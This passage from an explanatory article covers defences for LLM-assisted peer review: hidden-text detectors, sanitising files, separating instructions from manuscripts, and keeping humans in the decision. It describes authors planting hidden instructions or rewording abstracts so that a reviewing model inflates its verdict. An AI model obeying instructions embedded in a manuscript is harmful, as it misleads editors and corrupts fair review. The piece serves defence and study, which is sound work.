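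### Defences

Screening works best against hidden text and does nothing about rewording. Software can compare the words in a file with the words that appear on the page, and remove or report any that people can't see. ICML ran detectors for hidden text in 2026. Cleaning every file on arrival also protects reviewers who secretly paste papers into a chatbot, since they get the cleaned copy. A search for suspicious phrases will also flag papers that study prompt injection and quote examples. When conferences plant their own instructions, reviewers may blame the authors, as one did at NeurIPS. ICML asked reviewers to report their suspicions and review the rest of the paper as normal, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

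A conference that runs its own system can also separate the manuscript from the instructions and tell the model to treat everything in the manuscript as material to assess. GPT-5.4's resistance suggests that developers can train models to ignore instructions inside a manuscript, but Li, Xiong and colleagues didn't test any defences, so it is unknown how well this one would work in reviewing. Even if it worked perfectly, an author could still reword the abstract to influence the model, which has to read the abstract to judge the paper.

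*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* advises journals to control the model and its prompt themselves, and to verify the output before relying on it. Keeping the model and prompt secret gives only partial protection, because abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues had tuned to one model or prompt also raised scores with others, though less often. Secrecy also conflicts with Baumann and colleagues' call for conferences to publish their prompts.

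AAAI did not let the machine give scores, so authors had no official number to inflate. Authors can still try to get a kinder review, and Guo's test with the scores removed suggests that the criticisms alone convey much of the verdict. The 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing goes further in an experiment that Baumann and colleagues describe, showing machine reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers. Because the machine reviews play no part in the decision, authors have no motive to manipulate them, but the reviews also can't help anyone decide.

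Most proposals therefore keep the decision with a person. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that inflated reviews could still sway area chairs, though they didn't test this. Few of AAAI's committee members said the machine review had changed their view of a paper, which suggests its influence would be limited while human reviews are also available. It could be much greater at a journal that replaced its outside reviewers with models. The protection also depends on what the person reads. In the example from Yang and colleagues, an editor who read only the machine review would have seen the paper's two datasets described as a strength, and would have had to open the revised paper to find that they hadn't changed.
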